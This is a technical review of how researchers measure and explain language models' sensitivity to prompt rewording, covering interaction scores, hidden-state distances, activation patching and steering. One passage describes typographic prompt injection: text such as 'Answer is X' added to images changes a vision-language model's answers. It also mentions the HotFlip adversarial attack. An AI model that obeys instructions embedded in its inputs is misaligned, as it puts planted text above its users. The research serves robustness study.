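| Visible words | Score under template 1 | Score under template 2 |
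|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second only | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Joint interaction | 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7 | 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.4 |

Under template 1, the words contribute 0.2 and 0.1 separately and 0.7 together. Under template 2, their separate contributions add up to 1.4, and the joint interaction of −0.4 lowers the total to 1.0. The complete question has the same score under both templates, so neither the text nor the probability of the correct answer would show a difference.

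The full method also includes OR interactions, which take effect when at least one word in a set is visible. A fitting procedure divides each score between the two types in a way that keeps the interactions as small as possible in total. The method then rescales their sizes to run from 0 to 1 and calls those above 0.1 salient. If an interaction is *a* under one template and *b* under another, its relative change is

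|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|) / 2]

IPS is the average of this quantity over all interactions that are salient under at least one of the two templates, then over template pairs and questions. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 2.

The paper calls an interaction unstable if its sign reverses or its size more than doubles or halves. In its case studies, 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Across all questions where the answer did change, about half of the interactions reversed sign and at most 6.8 percent remained stable.

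### Four factors that lower IPS

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tested 50 open models, half of them from the Qwen family, on ARC and MMLU in its main study. The five templates differed only in details such as capital letters and colons. IPS ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The paper identifies four factors that reduce IPS.

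Fine-tuning on instructions lowered IPS in almost every pair of models. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 1.655 as a base model and 1.473 after tuning. OLMoE was an exception, with its score rising slightly from 1.711 to 1.723.

Larger models also tended to score lower. In the tuned Qwen2.5 series, IPS fell with each increase in size, from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. But the tuned OLMo 2 models hardly improved between 7 and 32 billion. In the first OLMo generation, which the paper leaves out of its comparison of sizes, the larger model scored higher, with 1.699 at 7 billion parameters and 1.632 at 1 billion. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same reversal with POSIX on MMLU.

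Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, generally scored lower than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. To check whether the number of active parameters explained this, the paper compared four pairs of models with similar numbers. The dense model scored lower in all four pairs, but in three of them it also had slightly more active parameters. The paired models also differ in training, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that architecture affects the score.

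IPS also fell when prompts included worked examples, and most of the drop came with the first example. However, these prompts also begin with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter. The printed templates without examples lack this instruction, so it may account for part of the drop.

The POSIX and IPS studies have similar findings on worked examples but not on fine-tuning. For template changes on MMLU, the difference is small, since fine-tuning lowered POSIX, which indicates greater stability, in three of the four model families. For paraphrased open-ended instructions, fine-tuning raised POSIX in all four families, while the IPS study found that it improved stability in this case too, mainly in tests of Llama 2.

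One possible explanation is that POSIX depends on the absolute size of log-probability differences, whereas IPS rescales its interactions. If tuning makes a model more confident in its particular wording and so enlarges all these differences, POSIX will rise but IPS may barely change. A claim that tuning makes models more or less sensitive is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### What the interactions can explain

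*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* proves that the interactions add up exactly to the model's score for every masked input. This would be true of any set of scores, including the invented ones in the two-word example, so it is not evidence that the model computes its answer by combining these interactions. The mathematics therefore does not support the claim in the paper's lay summary that the research found "the internal root cause of prompt sensitivity".

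The largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions are enough to approximate the scores closely. This is not guaranteed, and it shows that the model's behaviour has a compact description. But two models with different internal computations could have the same description. IPS is a grey-box measure because it uses only inputs and output probabilities. Showing that an interaction corresponds to something inside the model would require finding the activations responsible and altering them.

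Masking is also a problem because, if two templates give a complete question the same score, any difference between their interactions must come from the masked versions, which no user would send. The mask is often a padding or unknown-word token, and in many Qwen models it is also the end-of-text marker. A model could respond erratically to a question full of such markers and still handle the complete question reliably. The paper claims that this kind of masking avoids unnatural inputs, but that is hard to accept when most of a short question is missing.

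The formula for relative change can also exaggerate small effects. An interaction that moves from 0.11 to −0.01 gets the maximum value of 2, as does one that moves from 1.0 to −1.0. The ranking of models barely depends on the cutoff for salience, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 across cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.20, but this doesn't resolve the problem because every cutoff uses the same formula.

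IPS values are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the interactions under two templates were completely unrelated, with random signs and sizes spread evenly between 0 and 1, IPS would be 1.39, because half of the interactions would have opposite signs and receive a value of 2, while the rest would average 0.77. Of the 50 models, 47 scored higher than this. Real interactions are mostly close to zero, so 1.39 illustrates the problem but is not the right baseline for them. Comparing repeated runs of one template would give a noise floor, and comparing unrelated questions would give an upper reference point.

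The paper's main explanation is based on an interaction's order, the number of words it involves. Low-order interactions (up to a third of the words) were the most stable, and high-order ones (more than two thirds) were the least stable. All four factors mainly stabilised low-order interactions, and the paper presents this as their common mechanism.

Some of this pattern may follow from the arithmetic. An interaction among *k* words combines 2^k scores. If changing the template shifted each score by an independent random amount with standard deviation *σ*, the interaction would shift with a standard deviation of 2^(k/2)*σ*, which is 2*σ* for two words and 32*σ* for ten. High-order interactions could therefore look unstable even if the model handled complex relationships well, and training would help little while this accumulated noise dominated. Real shifts are probably not independent, and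 the fitting procedure changes the calculation, so it is unclear how much of the pattern this explains. The study also compares only existing models and prompts, so it doesn't show that stabilising low-order interactions would make answers more stable.

The most direct evidence that IPS matters for users is its correlation with output consistency, the share of questions that a model answers identically under all the templates. The paper plots the two and reports the expected negative correlation, but its text gives no coefficient. Because the correlation compares whole models, it does not show whether IPS can identify fragile answers within one model. A better test of the hidden instability would be to check whether unchanged answers with a high IPS are more likely to change under a new rewrite.

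The number of masked inputs limits such tests to short questions. The paper's 13-word question about which animal does not lay eggs requires 8,192 masked inputs per template, or 40,960 for all five. A 30-word question would require more than a billion per template. For longer instructions, the paper merges words into phrases and leaves common words such as "the" unmasked. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result depends on which phrases the researcher chooses.

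The method also needs the probability of the correct token for every masked input, so it cannot be used with services that return only text. The paper inserts its masks among the token vectors, which requires the model's weights even though the measure itself uses only probabilities.

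## Studies that measure how far internal states move

A researcher who has a model's weights can run two versions of a prompt and measure the distance between the hidden states they produce. This white-box method can detect a change even when the output text and token probabilities stay the same. But a hidden state can change a lot without affecting the answer.

### Choosing a layer and a position

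A 100-token prompt produces 2,800 hidden states in a 28-layer model like Qwen2.5-7B, so researchers have to choose which ones to compare. They often use the hidden states at the last position of the prompt, because only those states can reflect the whole prompt.

The choice of layers and token positions can change the result. *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the stability of hidden states in 16 models, using the last quarter of each model's layers. When the researchers instead used layers 40 to 60 percent of the way through, the models' ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the original. Averaging over all positions in the question, instead of using only the last, also changed the scores considerably, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.56.

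Comparing two prompts at every position is harder because a rewrite often changes the number of tokens.

| Position | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is | Is |
| 2 | Paris | Paris |
| 3 | in | really |
| 4 | France | in |
| 5 | ? | France |
| 6 | | ? |

An extra word shifts every token after it to a later position, so the comparison at position 4 is between "France" and "in", whose hidden states should differ even in a perfectly stable model. Typos can cause the same problem, because a misspelled word often splits into more tokens than the correct one.

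Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, cut their texts to 128 tokens so that each pair had the same number of hidden states. This makes the calculation possible but does not line up the words. They warn that when a change can alter the token count, as typos and synonyms can, their position-by-position results mix real internal changes with misalignment.

Using only the last position avoids most of this problem, but the last tokens can differ too. Of the 12 templates that Liu and Chu used, some end with "Answer:" and others with the text of the last option. Some of the distance between the resulting hidden states may reflect these different endings.

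### Measures of distance

The two simplest measures compare one hidden state, *h*, with another, *h′*:

Euclidean distance = ‖h − h′‖ = √[Σ_k (h_k − h′_k)²]

cosine distance = 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector, and *h* · *h′* is the sum of the products of matching entries. Euclidean distance depends on both length and direction, while cosine distance depends only on direction, so the two can rank the same moves differently. If a state moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 and the cosine distance is 0. If it moves from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the distances are 1.41 and 0.04.

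In real models, which of two hidden states moved further can depend on the distance measure. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) added text to images and asked models questions about the images. The hidden state at the end of an open-ended prompt moved further in Euclidean distance than the average state over a freely written answer (1,027 versus 484), but less far in cosine distance (0.134 versus 0.180).

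Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two whole sets of hidden states. The researcher arranges each set as a table with one row per position, then subtracts each column's average. If *A* and *B* are the resulting tables, then

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets have the same internal arrangement, apart from any rotation or uniform scaling, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. If a rewrite shifts every state by the same vector, subtracting the averages removes the shift and CKA stays at 1, however long the vector is.

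Intrinsic dimension describes the number of independent directions in which a set of states varies. Points along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Chan and colleagues estimate it from the distances *r₁* and *r₂* between each of *N* states and its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

d = N / Σ_i ln(r₂ / r₁)

If every state's second neighbour is 10 percent further away than its first, *d* is about 10.5. A change in *d* shows that the set of states has changed shape, but it does not measure how far any state has moved.

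### The first-order bound

None of these measures refers to the answer. Liu and Chu connect distance to the output with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function by a straight line near a chosen point. Let *h₀* and *h₁* be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let Δ*h* = *h₁* − *h₀* be the displacement. The gradient *g* lists how quickly the log-probability of a token *y* changes as each entry of *h₀* changes. For a small displacement,

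log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · Δh = ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖ cos θ

where *θ* is the angle between the gradient and the displacement. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖Δh‖

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the approximate change, which may be smaller. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0).

| Displacement | Distance | Upper bound | First-order change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
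| (0, 5) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The displacement (0, 5) is perpendicular to the gradient, so it doesn't change the token's probability to first order. The other displacement is a tenth as long but makes the token about 2.7 times less likely.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 0.017. A random displacement would therefore typically produce less than 2 percent of the change that the bound allows. Displacements caused by rewording are not random, but the example shows how loose the bound can be.

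The straight-line approximation can also fail when the displacement is large. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of −0.105, which can rise by at most 0.105 because a probability cannot exceed 1. With the gradient (2, 0), the approximation predicts that a displacement of (0.5, 0) will raise the log-probability by 1, which is impossible. The real change could also exceed the bound, because the bound applies only to the approximation. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a first-order expansion may introduce errors and plan to add higher-order terms.

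### Do models push equivalent prompts apart?

Liu and Chu tested eleven models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and on open-ended instructions from Alpaca. In Llama 3.2 3B on ARC-Challenge, the displacement between equivalent prompts grew from close to 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of displacement and gradient still tended to increase. The bound rose across the layers in every model and dataset.

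Liu and Chu contrast language models with ResNet-101, an image classifier. Its internal states for images of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. According to Liu and Chu, language models are sensitive to wording because they do not bring equivalent prompts together in this way.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ResNet distances are between vectors rescaled to a length of 1, which can never be more than 2 apart. A displacement of 70 means the language models' states were not rescaled this way. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, the Euclidean distance between two states will grow even if the angle between them stays the same.

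Liu and Chu's results also show that a higher bound does not always mean a larger change. They repeated the calculation for tokens other than the correct answer. The bound was higher for digits than for the option letters, but the log-probability of digits changed much less.

The average bound over a model's layers was positively correlated with PromptSensiScore within each of the four series. But three of the series contain only three models each, and the Llama series contains only two, which a straight line always fits perfectly. If the sign of each correlation were random, all four would be positive one time in 16.

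Liu and Chu then tested the role of the hidden states directly by overwriting a hidden state from one prompt with the matching state from an equivalent prompt and letting the model finish its calculation. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability between the prompts was 2.49 nats without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. The difference shrank in all eleven models.

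This is good evidence that the replaced states affect the answer, but Liu and Chu go further and conclude that the size of the displacement causes prompt sensitivity. Overwriting a state removes the whole displacement at once, including any part that has no effect on the answer, so the test cannot separate the effect of the displacement's size from that of its direction. The remaining difference also shows that later layers use information outside the replaced state, such as the states at other positions.

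In the same study, typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The paper's main text reports that misaligning a template's tokens moved the hidden state further than swapping in synonyms, but its appendix reports the opposite.

In nine of the eleven models, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the answer's logit than the choice of question did. Some of this effect may come from how the templates end, since a letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" but not after the last option. The logit could therefore differ between templates even when the model's written answer is the same, which is also the problem with log-likelihood scoring.

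### Different measures, different rankings

Chan and colleagues compared output and internal measures on 300 passages, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They damaged the text in six ways, and only two of these, swapping in synonyms and adding typos, come close to preserving the meaning. The study therefore mostly tests robustness to corrupted text rather than prompt sensitivity.

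The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 model at a damage rate of 30 percent. Output divergence is the number of edits needed to turn one generated text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p* over the tokens, and a higher value means the model predicts the text less well. The negative log-likelihood for undamaged text was 3.92.

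| Change to the text | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

The most disruptive kind of damage depends on the measure. Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens harmed prediction most. Among the internal measures, CKA was lowest for random characters and typos, although misaligned tokens may partly explain this. Random tokens increased intrinsic dimension most, while random characters and typos reduced it in the early layers.

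Comparisons between model families have the same problem. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30 percent of tokens at random, intrinsic dimension changed more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models. But negative log-likelihood rose by about 0.86 less in the GPT-2 models, so prediction worsened less in the family with the larger internal change. The families use different tokenizers, which makes their likelihoods hard to compare.

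The measures did agree in a more controlled test. Chan and colleagues compared HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find especially harmful replacement tokens, with random replacements at the same positions, so any difference in the results must come from the choice of tokens. In the smallest GPT-2 model, HotFlip raised negative log-likelihood to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens. It also changed the generated text more, lowered CKA further and increased intrinsic dimension more.

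Chan and colleagues also looked for the attention heads involved, using activation patching. They copied a head's output from the run on clean text into the run on damaged text and measured how much of the lost performance returned. They then compared this recovery with the head's copying score, which reflects how strongly the head promotes the token it reads. Across GPT-2's 144 heads, the correlation between copying score and recovery of negative log-likelihood was 0.736 for random tokens and 0.603 for shuffling.

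A separate analysis that adjusted for each head's layer and the size of its weights still found correlations of 0.733 and 0.505. Chan and colleagues do not claim that this association is causal. Patching shows that restoring a head's output helps, but heads with high copying scores might help because they are influential in general, rather than because they copy.

### Shifts that all questions share

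A new prompt format may move the hidden states for every question in much the same way. Shi and colleagues tried to separate this shared shift from changes specific to one question. They presented 4,411 facts and mathematics problems in 76,766 prompts that varied the wording, format, context or language.

The researchers first mapped the states from different layers into a common space. For each type of rewrite, they then found the combination of rotation, scaling and shift that brought the states closest to their original positions. They fitted this correction on some questions and applied it to others. It removed 93.2 to 95.8 percent of the squared displacement, so nearly all of that displacement was common to many questions.

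An uncorrected distance, like the one Liu and Chu used, could therefore be mostly shared movement. A shared shift could still be harmful, since a new format could push the answers to every question towards option A, but it is little help in identifying which answers are fragile.

Shi and colleagues divide the remaining displacement by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If *D* is the result, averaged over layers, their latent state stability score is

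LSS = 1 / (1 + D)

A score of 1 means no remaining displacement. A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moved its state as far as the typical distance between two different facts. A second score, knowledge topology stability (KTS), uses Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the ranking of distances between all pairs of items in a group stays the same after a rewrite.

Among items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally answered correctly, accuracy on new types of rewrite was 83.8 percent for items with high LSS and 66.3 percent for items with low LSS. It was 90.1 percent for items with high KTS and 65.8 percent for items with low KTS. Shi and colleagues left the rewrites used to measure accuracy out of the stability scores, so the association is real. But it does not show that unstable states cause errors, because difficult facts might have both less stable states and less reliable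 answers.

The scores also improve failure prediction only slightly when added to output features. For Qwen2.5-7B, a predictor using only output features had an AUROC of 0.7150. Adding LSS raised it to 0.7169, and adding both scores raised it to 0.7333. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding both scores raised the AUROC from 0.5993 to 0.6154.

A model's answer often stays the same even when its internal states move far. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B had an average LSS of 0.407, which corresponds to moving about 1.5 times the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind, but its accuracy was still 81.4 percent.

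More accurate models do not always have more stable states. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a higher average accuracy than the 14-billion version (81.1 versus 78.4 percent) but a lower LSS (0.480 versus 0.545). Shi and colleagues found similar cases in 43 further model configurations. Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-34B both had an accuracy of about 96 percent, but LSS values of 0.712 and 0.585. Comparisons between models need caution, because using the raw hidden states instead of the common space produced a ranking that correlated only 0.47 with the original.

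### Comparing movement with a control

A raw distance has no obvious scale, so Wani and colleagues compare it with the average distance between the hidden states for unrelated images. The table shows their results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images and text, on a set of multiple-choice questions. Movement is the cosine distance as a percentage of that average.

| Change to the image | Movement | Changed answers |
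|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Scaling and padding | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Added text | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The six types of image change ranked in the same order by how far they moved the internal states and by how many answers they changed, but the two measures were not proportional. Added text moved the states almost nine times as far as rotation did but changed only 1.6 times as many answers. Overall, 37.6 percent of images had at least one version that changed the answer.

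The added text can also be relevant to the question, as in "Answer is X". Wani and colleagues describe its effect as prompt injection, in which a model treats text within its input as an instruction. Random strings changed only 6.4 percent of answers and empty boxes 4.3 percent. If a model can read such a message, the message should change its internal states, even if it doesn't affect the answer.

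The 77.7 percent figure comes from hidden states averaged over a freely written answer, so it partly reflects differences in wording. Wani and colleagues therefore rely more on states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Added text still moved those states much further than the geometric changes did.

### Divergence as the model writes

Small differences between hidden states can also grow while a model generates its answer. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, study this growth with chaos theory. They add a small random vector of fixed length to the token vectors of a prompt, let the model generate from the original and altered versions, and track the hidden state of the newest token. If the distance between two runs starts at *d₀* and grows exponentially, then after *t* tokens it is approximately

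d_t = d₀ e^(λt)

The number *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent. If the distance grows from 0.001 to 0.1 over 20 tokens, *λ* is ln(100)/20 = 0.23, so the distance doubles about every three tokens. A positive exponent is a sign of chaos when the states also stay within a limited region.

Jaca and colleagues report both positive and negative exponents, but the runs separate in sudden jumps. We would expect this pattern if small internal differences had little effect until they changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores. A single exponent would average over the jumps and the stretches between them, so it would not show when a token is likely to change.

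They also examined the parts of the model separately. Attention and the feed-forward network, which transforms each position's state individually, amplified small differences. Normalisation, which rescales the states, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, counteracted this growth.

The results are only indirect evidence about prompt sensitivity, because a random change to the token vectors may not correspond to any possible wording. Internal states can also diverge and still lead to the same conclusion, as the two derivations in the economics-exam experiment showed.

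### When distance can rule out a change

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how much movement a prediction can tolerate. Their Token Constraint Bound applies to the final hidden state, which the model multiplies by an output vector *w_i* to get the logit of each token *i*. If *p_i* is the token's probability and *μ* is the average of the output vectors weighted by these probabilities, then

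δ = ε / √[Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²]

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable change in the list of probabilities, measured as a Euclidean distance. To first order, any displacement shorter than *δ* keeps the change within *ε*. Liu and colleagues set *ε* to 1 because they want relative values. But two lists of probabilities can be at most 1.41 apart, so an *ε* of 1 allows an almost complete reversal.

The paper describes the bound as the largest movement a model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly, but the formula measures something else. For example, if two tokens' output vectors are a distance of 1 apart, the shortest movement that can switch the model's choice between them equals the margin between their logits.

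| Probability of the leading token | Token Constraint Bound | Shortest movement that can switch the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2.95 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 7.86 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 4.60 |

When the tokens are tied, the bound is still 2.83, even though the slightest movement can determine which token the model chooses. The bound reflects how quickly the probabilities change, not how close the model is to choosing a different token.

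In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective vocabulary size, 1 / Σ *p_i*², which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Its correlation with the margin was −0.40. By this measure, the model therefore tended to be more stable when it was less certain. On 360 prompts chosen to produce confident predictions, the correlation with the margin was 0.62, so the bound is more useful when the model is confident.

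A wrong answer can also have a high bound. In one mathematics problem, adding the clarification "7 days" to the question reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 0 but raised the bound from 8.20 to 46.97. With a different instruction and no worked examples, the bound was 49,450 and the answer was still wrong.

The shortest movement that can switch a token is a better guide to stability. For a leading token 1 and a rival 2 with logits *z₁* and *z₂*, it is

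(z₁ − z₂) / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

This is exact, because the logits depend linearly on the final hidden state. If a rewrite moves that state by less than this amount for every rival, greedy decoding chooses the same next token. A larger movement changes the choice only if it raises a rival's logit relative to the chosen token's by more than the margin, so distance alone can't establish that the next token will change.

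## Experiments that alter internal states

Large changes in a hidden state can accompany wrong answers without causing them, so reading activations establishes only an association. To test for causation, researchers alter an activation while keeping the prompt and weights the same. If the output then changes by more than the noise floor, the edit caused the change.

The main techniques are activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another; component removal, which disables part of the model; and steering, which pushes hidden states along a chosen direction.

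### Activation patching

*PatchLens* (2026) explains patching with two prompts. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and let the model compute the rest.

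If the output shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation was enough to cause the shift in that prompt. Researchers usually repeat the replacement across many layers and positions to find where the effect is strongest. If nothing changes, the relevant information may be elsewhere, or the model may hold copies of it in several places.

To study prompt sensitivity with patching, researchers pair a question with its rewrite. For example, *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) applies patching to rewrites that keep a text's meaning but shift the model's stance. The choice of pair matters because the altered prompt essentially defines the task, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes. If a rewrite changes the meaning, patching will find the parts of the model that process meaning.

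A common way to score a patch is the share of the lost margin that it restores. Here the margin *m* is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, so a negative margin means a wrong answer:

recovery = (m_patched − m_rewrite) / (m_original − m_rewrite)

If rewording lowers the margin from 4 to −1 and the patch raises it to 1.5, the patch has recovered half of the lost margin and the answer is correct again. If rewording lowers the margin from 2 to −4, recovering half of the loss raises it only to −1, and the answer is still wrong. Studies should therefore report how many answers the patch restores as well as the average recovery. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports both for a medical model that takes images and text. It patched one internal feature in 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer. The patch recovered 44.8 percent of the margin on average but fully reversed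 only 23 of the flips, so this feature is at most part of the explanation.

Results can also depend on the experimenter's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way a prompt is corrupted can change the conclusions, and that some corruptions may make the model behave abnormally.

### Component removal

Patching tests whether an activation is enough to change the output, while removal tests whether a component, such as an attention head, is necessary for the output. In a removal experiment, the researcher runs the prompt normally, runs it again with the component's output overwritten by a neutral value, and compares the results.

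The choice of neutral value can affect the result. Suppose a head outputs (5, 1) for a question and (5, −1) for its rewrite. Replacing both with (0, 0) removes the difference, but it also removes the 5 that later layers always receive, which could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the difference. Using the average, (5, 0), removes the difference and keeps the 5. Researchers can also insert the component's output from another prompt, so that later layers receive a value the head actually produces.

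When a component is removed, later components sometimes compensate for its absence. Liu and Chen (2026) call this self-repair in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Removal can therefore understate a component's normal role, and an unchanged answer does not prove that the component was inactive.

### Steering

A steering vector represents a concept as a direction in hidden-state space. The simplest method takes the average hidden state for texts that express the concept and subtracts the average for texts that express its opposite. If *v* is the result, the researcher replaces a hidden state *h* with

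h′ = h + λv

where *λ* sets the strength and sign of the push. Unlike patching, this doesn't require a matching second prompt, so one vector can be applied to thousands of inputs. But the two groups of texts may differ in more than the intended concept. If the feminine texts mention nurses more often and the masculine texts mention engineers, a gender vector will also carry information about occupations.

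### Controls

A large enough edit can change almost any answer, so researchers need comparisons that rule out less interesting explanations.

| Control | Procedure | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Add random vectors of the same length | Any edit of this size has the same effect |
| Other sites | Make equal-sized edits at other layers, positions or components | The location doesn't matter |
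| Unrelated donors | Use activations from other questions | Any realistic activation would work |
| General damage | Apply the edit where the answer should not change | The edit simply disrupts the model |

Random directions are a weak control on their own. A random edit is usually almost perpendicular to any direction that affects the answer, so it tends to have little effect. It can also be too disruptive to show whether wrong answers can be repaired. Hu and colleagues found that random edits to Gemma 4 31B strongly disrupted answers that had been correct. It is therefore useful to add controls that use internal states taken from real prompts.

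Comparing the effects of edits at different sites in a model is fair only if the edits are of similar size. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined how a system prompt, the set of instructions placed before a user's message, changes a model's activations. It replaced the activations with those from a run without the system prompt, first in the five layers that had changed most and then in the five that had changed least. Replacing an activation with a nearly identical one is likely to do little in any layer, so this comparison favours the most-changed layers.

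### Three quantities that predict failures

Hu and colleagues provide the most detailed experiments on reworded questions. They gave two models 500 MMLU questions, each in its original form and six rewritten ones. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original form. Qwen3-32B then answered 193 of 2,394 rewrites incorrectly (8 percent), and Gemma 4 31B answered 185 of 2,568 incorrectly (7 percent).

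Before altering any activations, they looked for quantities that predict failures. They measured three, all at the last position of the prompt:

- The clean margin is the margin *m* under the original prompt.
- The displacement is the distance between the hidden states for the original and the rewrite at the start of a window of layers.
- The gain is the distance at the end of the window divided by the distance at the start. A gain of 1.5 means that these layers pushed the two states 50 percent further apart.

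The clean margin alone predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.869 in Qwen and 0.787 in Gemma. Adding displacement and gain raised these figures to 0.953 and 0.910. Each test used questions and a type of rewrite that were not in the predictor's training data. But Hu and colleagues chose the windows after comparing results at different depths on the same dataset, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

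Differences in difficulty cannot fully explain the result. For 92 questions, some rewrites made Qwen fail and others did not. Comparing rewrites of the same question keeps the clean margin fixed, and the rewrite that made Qwen fail had the higher gain in 78 percent of these comparisons.

The predictor was less impressive on ReClor, a test of logical reading. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the clean margin alone. It also predicted an average failure rate of 10 percent when the actual rate was 2.5 percent. With only 15 failures, the AUROCs are imprecise, but the extra internal measurements did not clearly help.

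### Why gain leaves out direction

Let *δ_a* be the difference between the two hidden states at the start of the window, and *δ_b* the difference at the end. We can split *δ_b* into a part along *δ_a* and a part perpendicular to it:

δ_b = (1 + q)δ_a + r

The number *q* describes how much the window stretches or shrinks the original difference, and *r* is the new sideways part. If *ρ* is the length of *r* divided by the length of *δ_a*, Pythagoras' theorem gives the gain *G*:

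G² = (1 + q)² + ρ²

Suppose *q* = −0.2 and *ρ* = 0.6. The window shrinks the original difference by 20 percent and adds a perpendicular difference 60 percent as long as the original. Then G² = 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the distance between the states does not change, whichever perpendicular direction the added difference takes.

The direction can still determine the answer. In a made-up example with three dimensions, let *δ_a* be (10, 0, 0) and the clean margin be 2. Suppose the margin falls by 0.5 for each unit of movement along the second dimension and does not depend on the other two.

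| δ_b | Gain | Change in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 0) | 1 | −3 | −1 (wrong answer) |
| (8, −6, 0) | 1 | +3 | 5 |
| (8, 0, 6) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All three rewrites have the same clean margin, displacement and gain, so the predictor would give them the same risk, although only one fails.

In Qwen, the sideways part accounted for about 87 percent of the difference in average squared gain between failed and successful rewrites. Hu and colleagues tested whether its direction matters by giving failed rewrites the sideways direction of a successful rewrite of the same question, keeping *q*, *ρ* and the displacement fixed. This repaired 33 of 44 failures (75 percent). Giving successful rewrites the sideways direction of failed ones caused errors in 34 percent of cases, compared with about 1 percent for random rotations of the same size.

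Random rotations also repaired about 39 percent of the failures, so part of the benefit seems to come from moving the state away from a harmful direction, whatever the new direction is. Using the successful rewrite's direction has a clear additional benefit over random rotations.

### Repairing failed answers

A simpler edit moves the rewritten prompt's hidden state towards the original prompt's state. At layer 54 of Qwen, moving it halfway repaired 51 percent of 187 failures, and replacing it with the original state repaired 81 percent. In a separate test on 72 failures, the halfway move again repaired 51 percent, while random edits of the same length repaired 3 percent.

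The effect of an edit also depended on the layer. When Hu and colleagues made edits of equal length at six layers, the average improvement in the margin rose from 0.02 at layer 40 to 0.47 at layer 54, then fell slightly to 0.42 at layer 56. Edits closer to the output are therefore not always more effective.

They then looked for a smaller component responsible for the effect. The candidates were the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 53 and 54, at the last position of the prompt. For each component, they subtracted its output for the rewrite from its output for the original. They added this difference during the rewrite's run to repair the answer and subtracted it during the original's run to damage it.

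In the initial test on held-out ReClor questions, the edit's average effect on the margin across 244 rewrites was indistinguishable from that of random edits. Only three of the rewrites were failures, and the edit repaired none of them. It did bring the hidden states at the end of the window about 10 percent closer together, which is further evidence that reducing the distance between states does not necessarily restore the answer.

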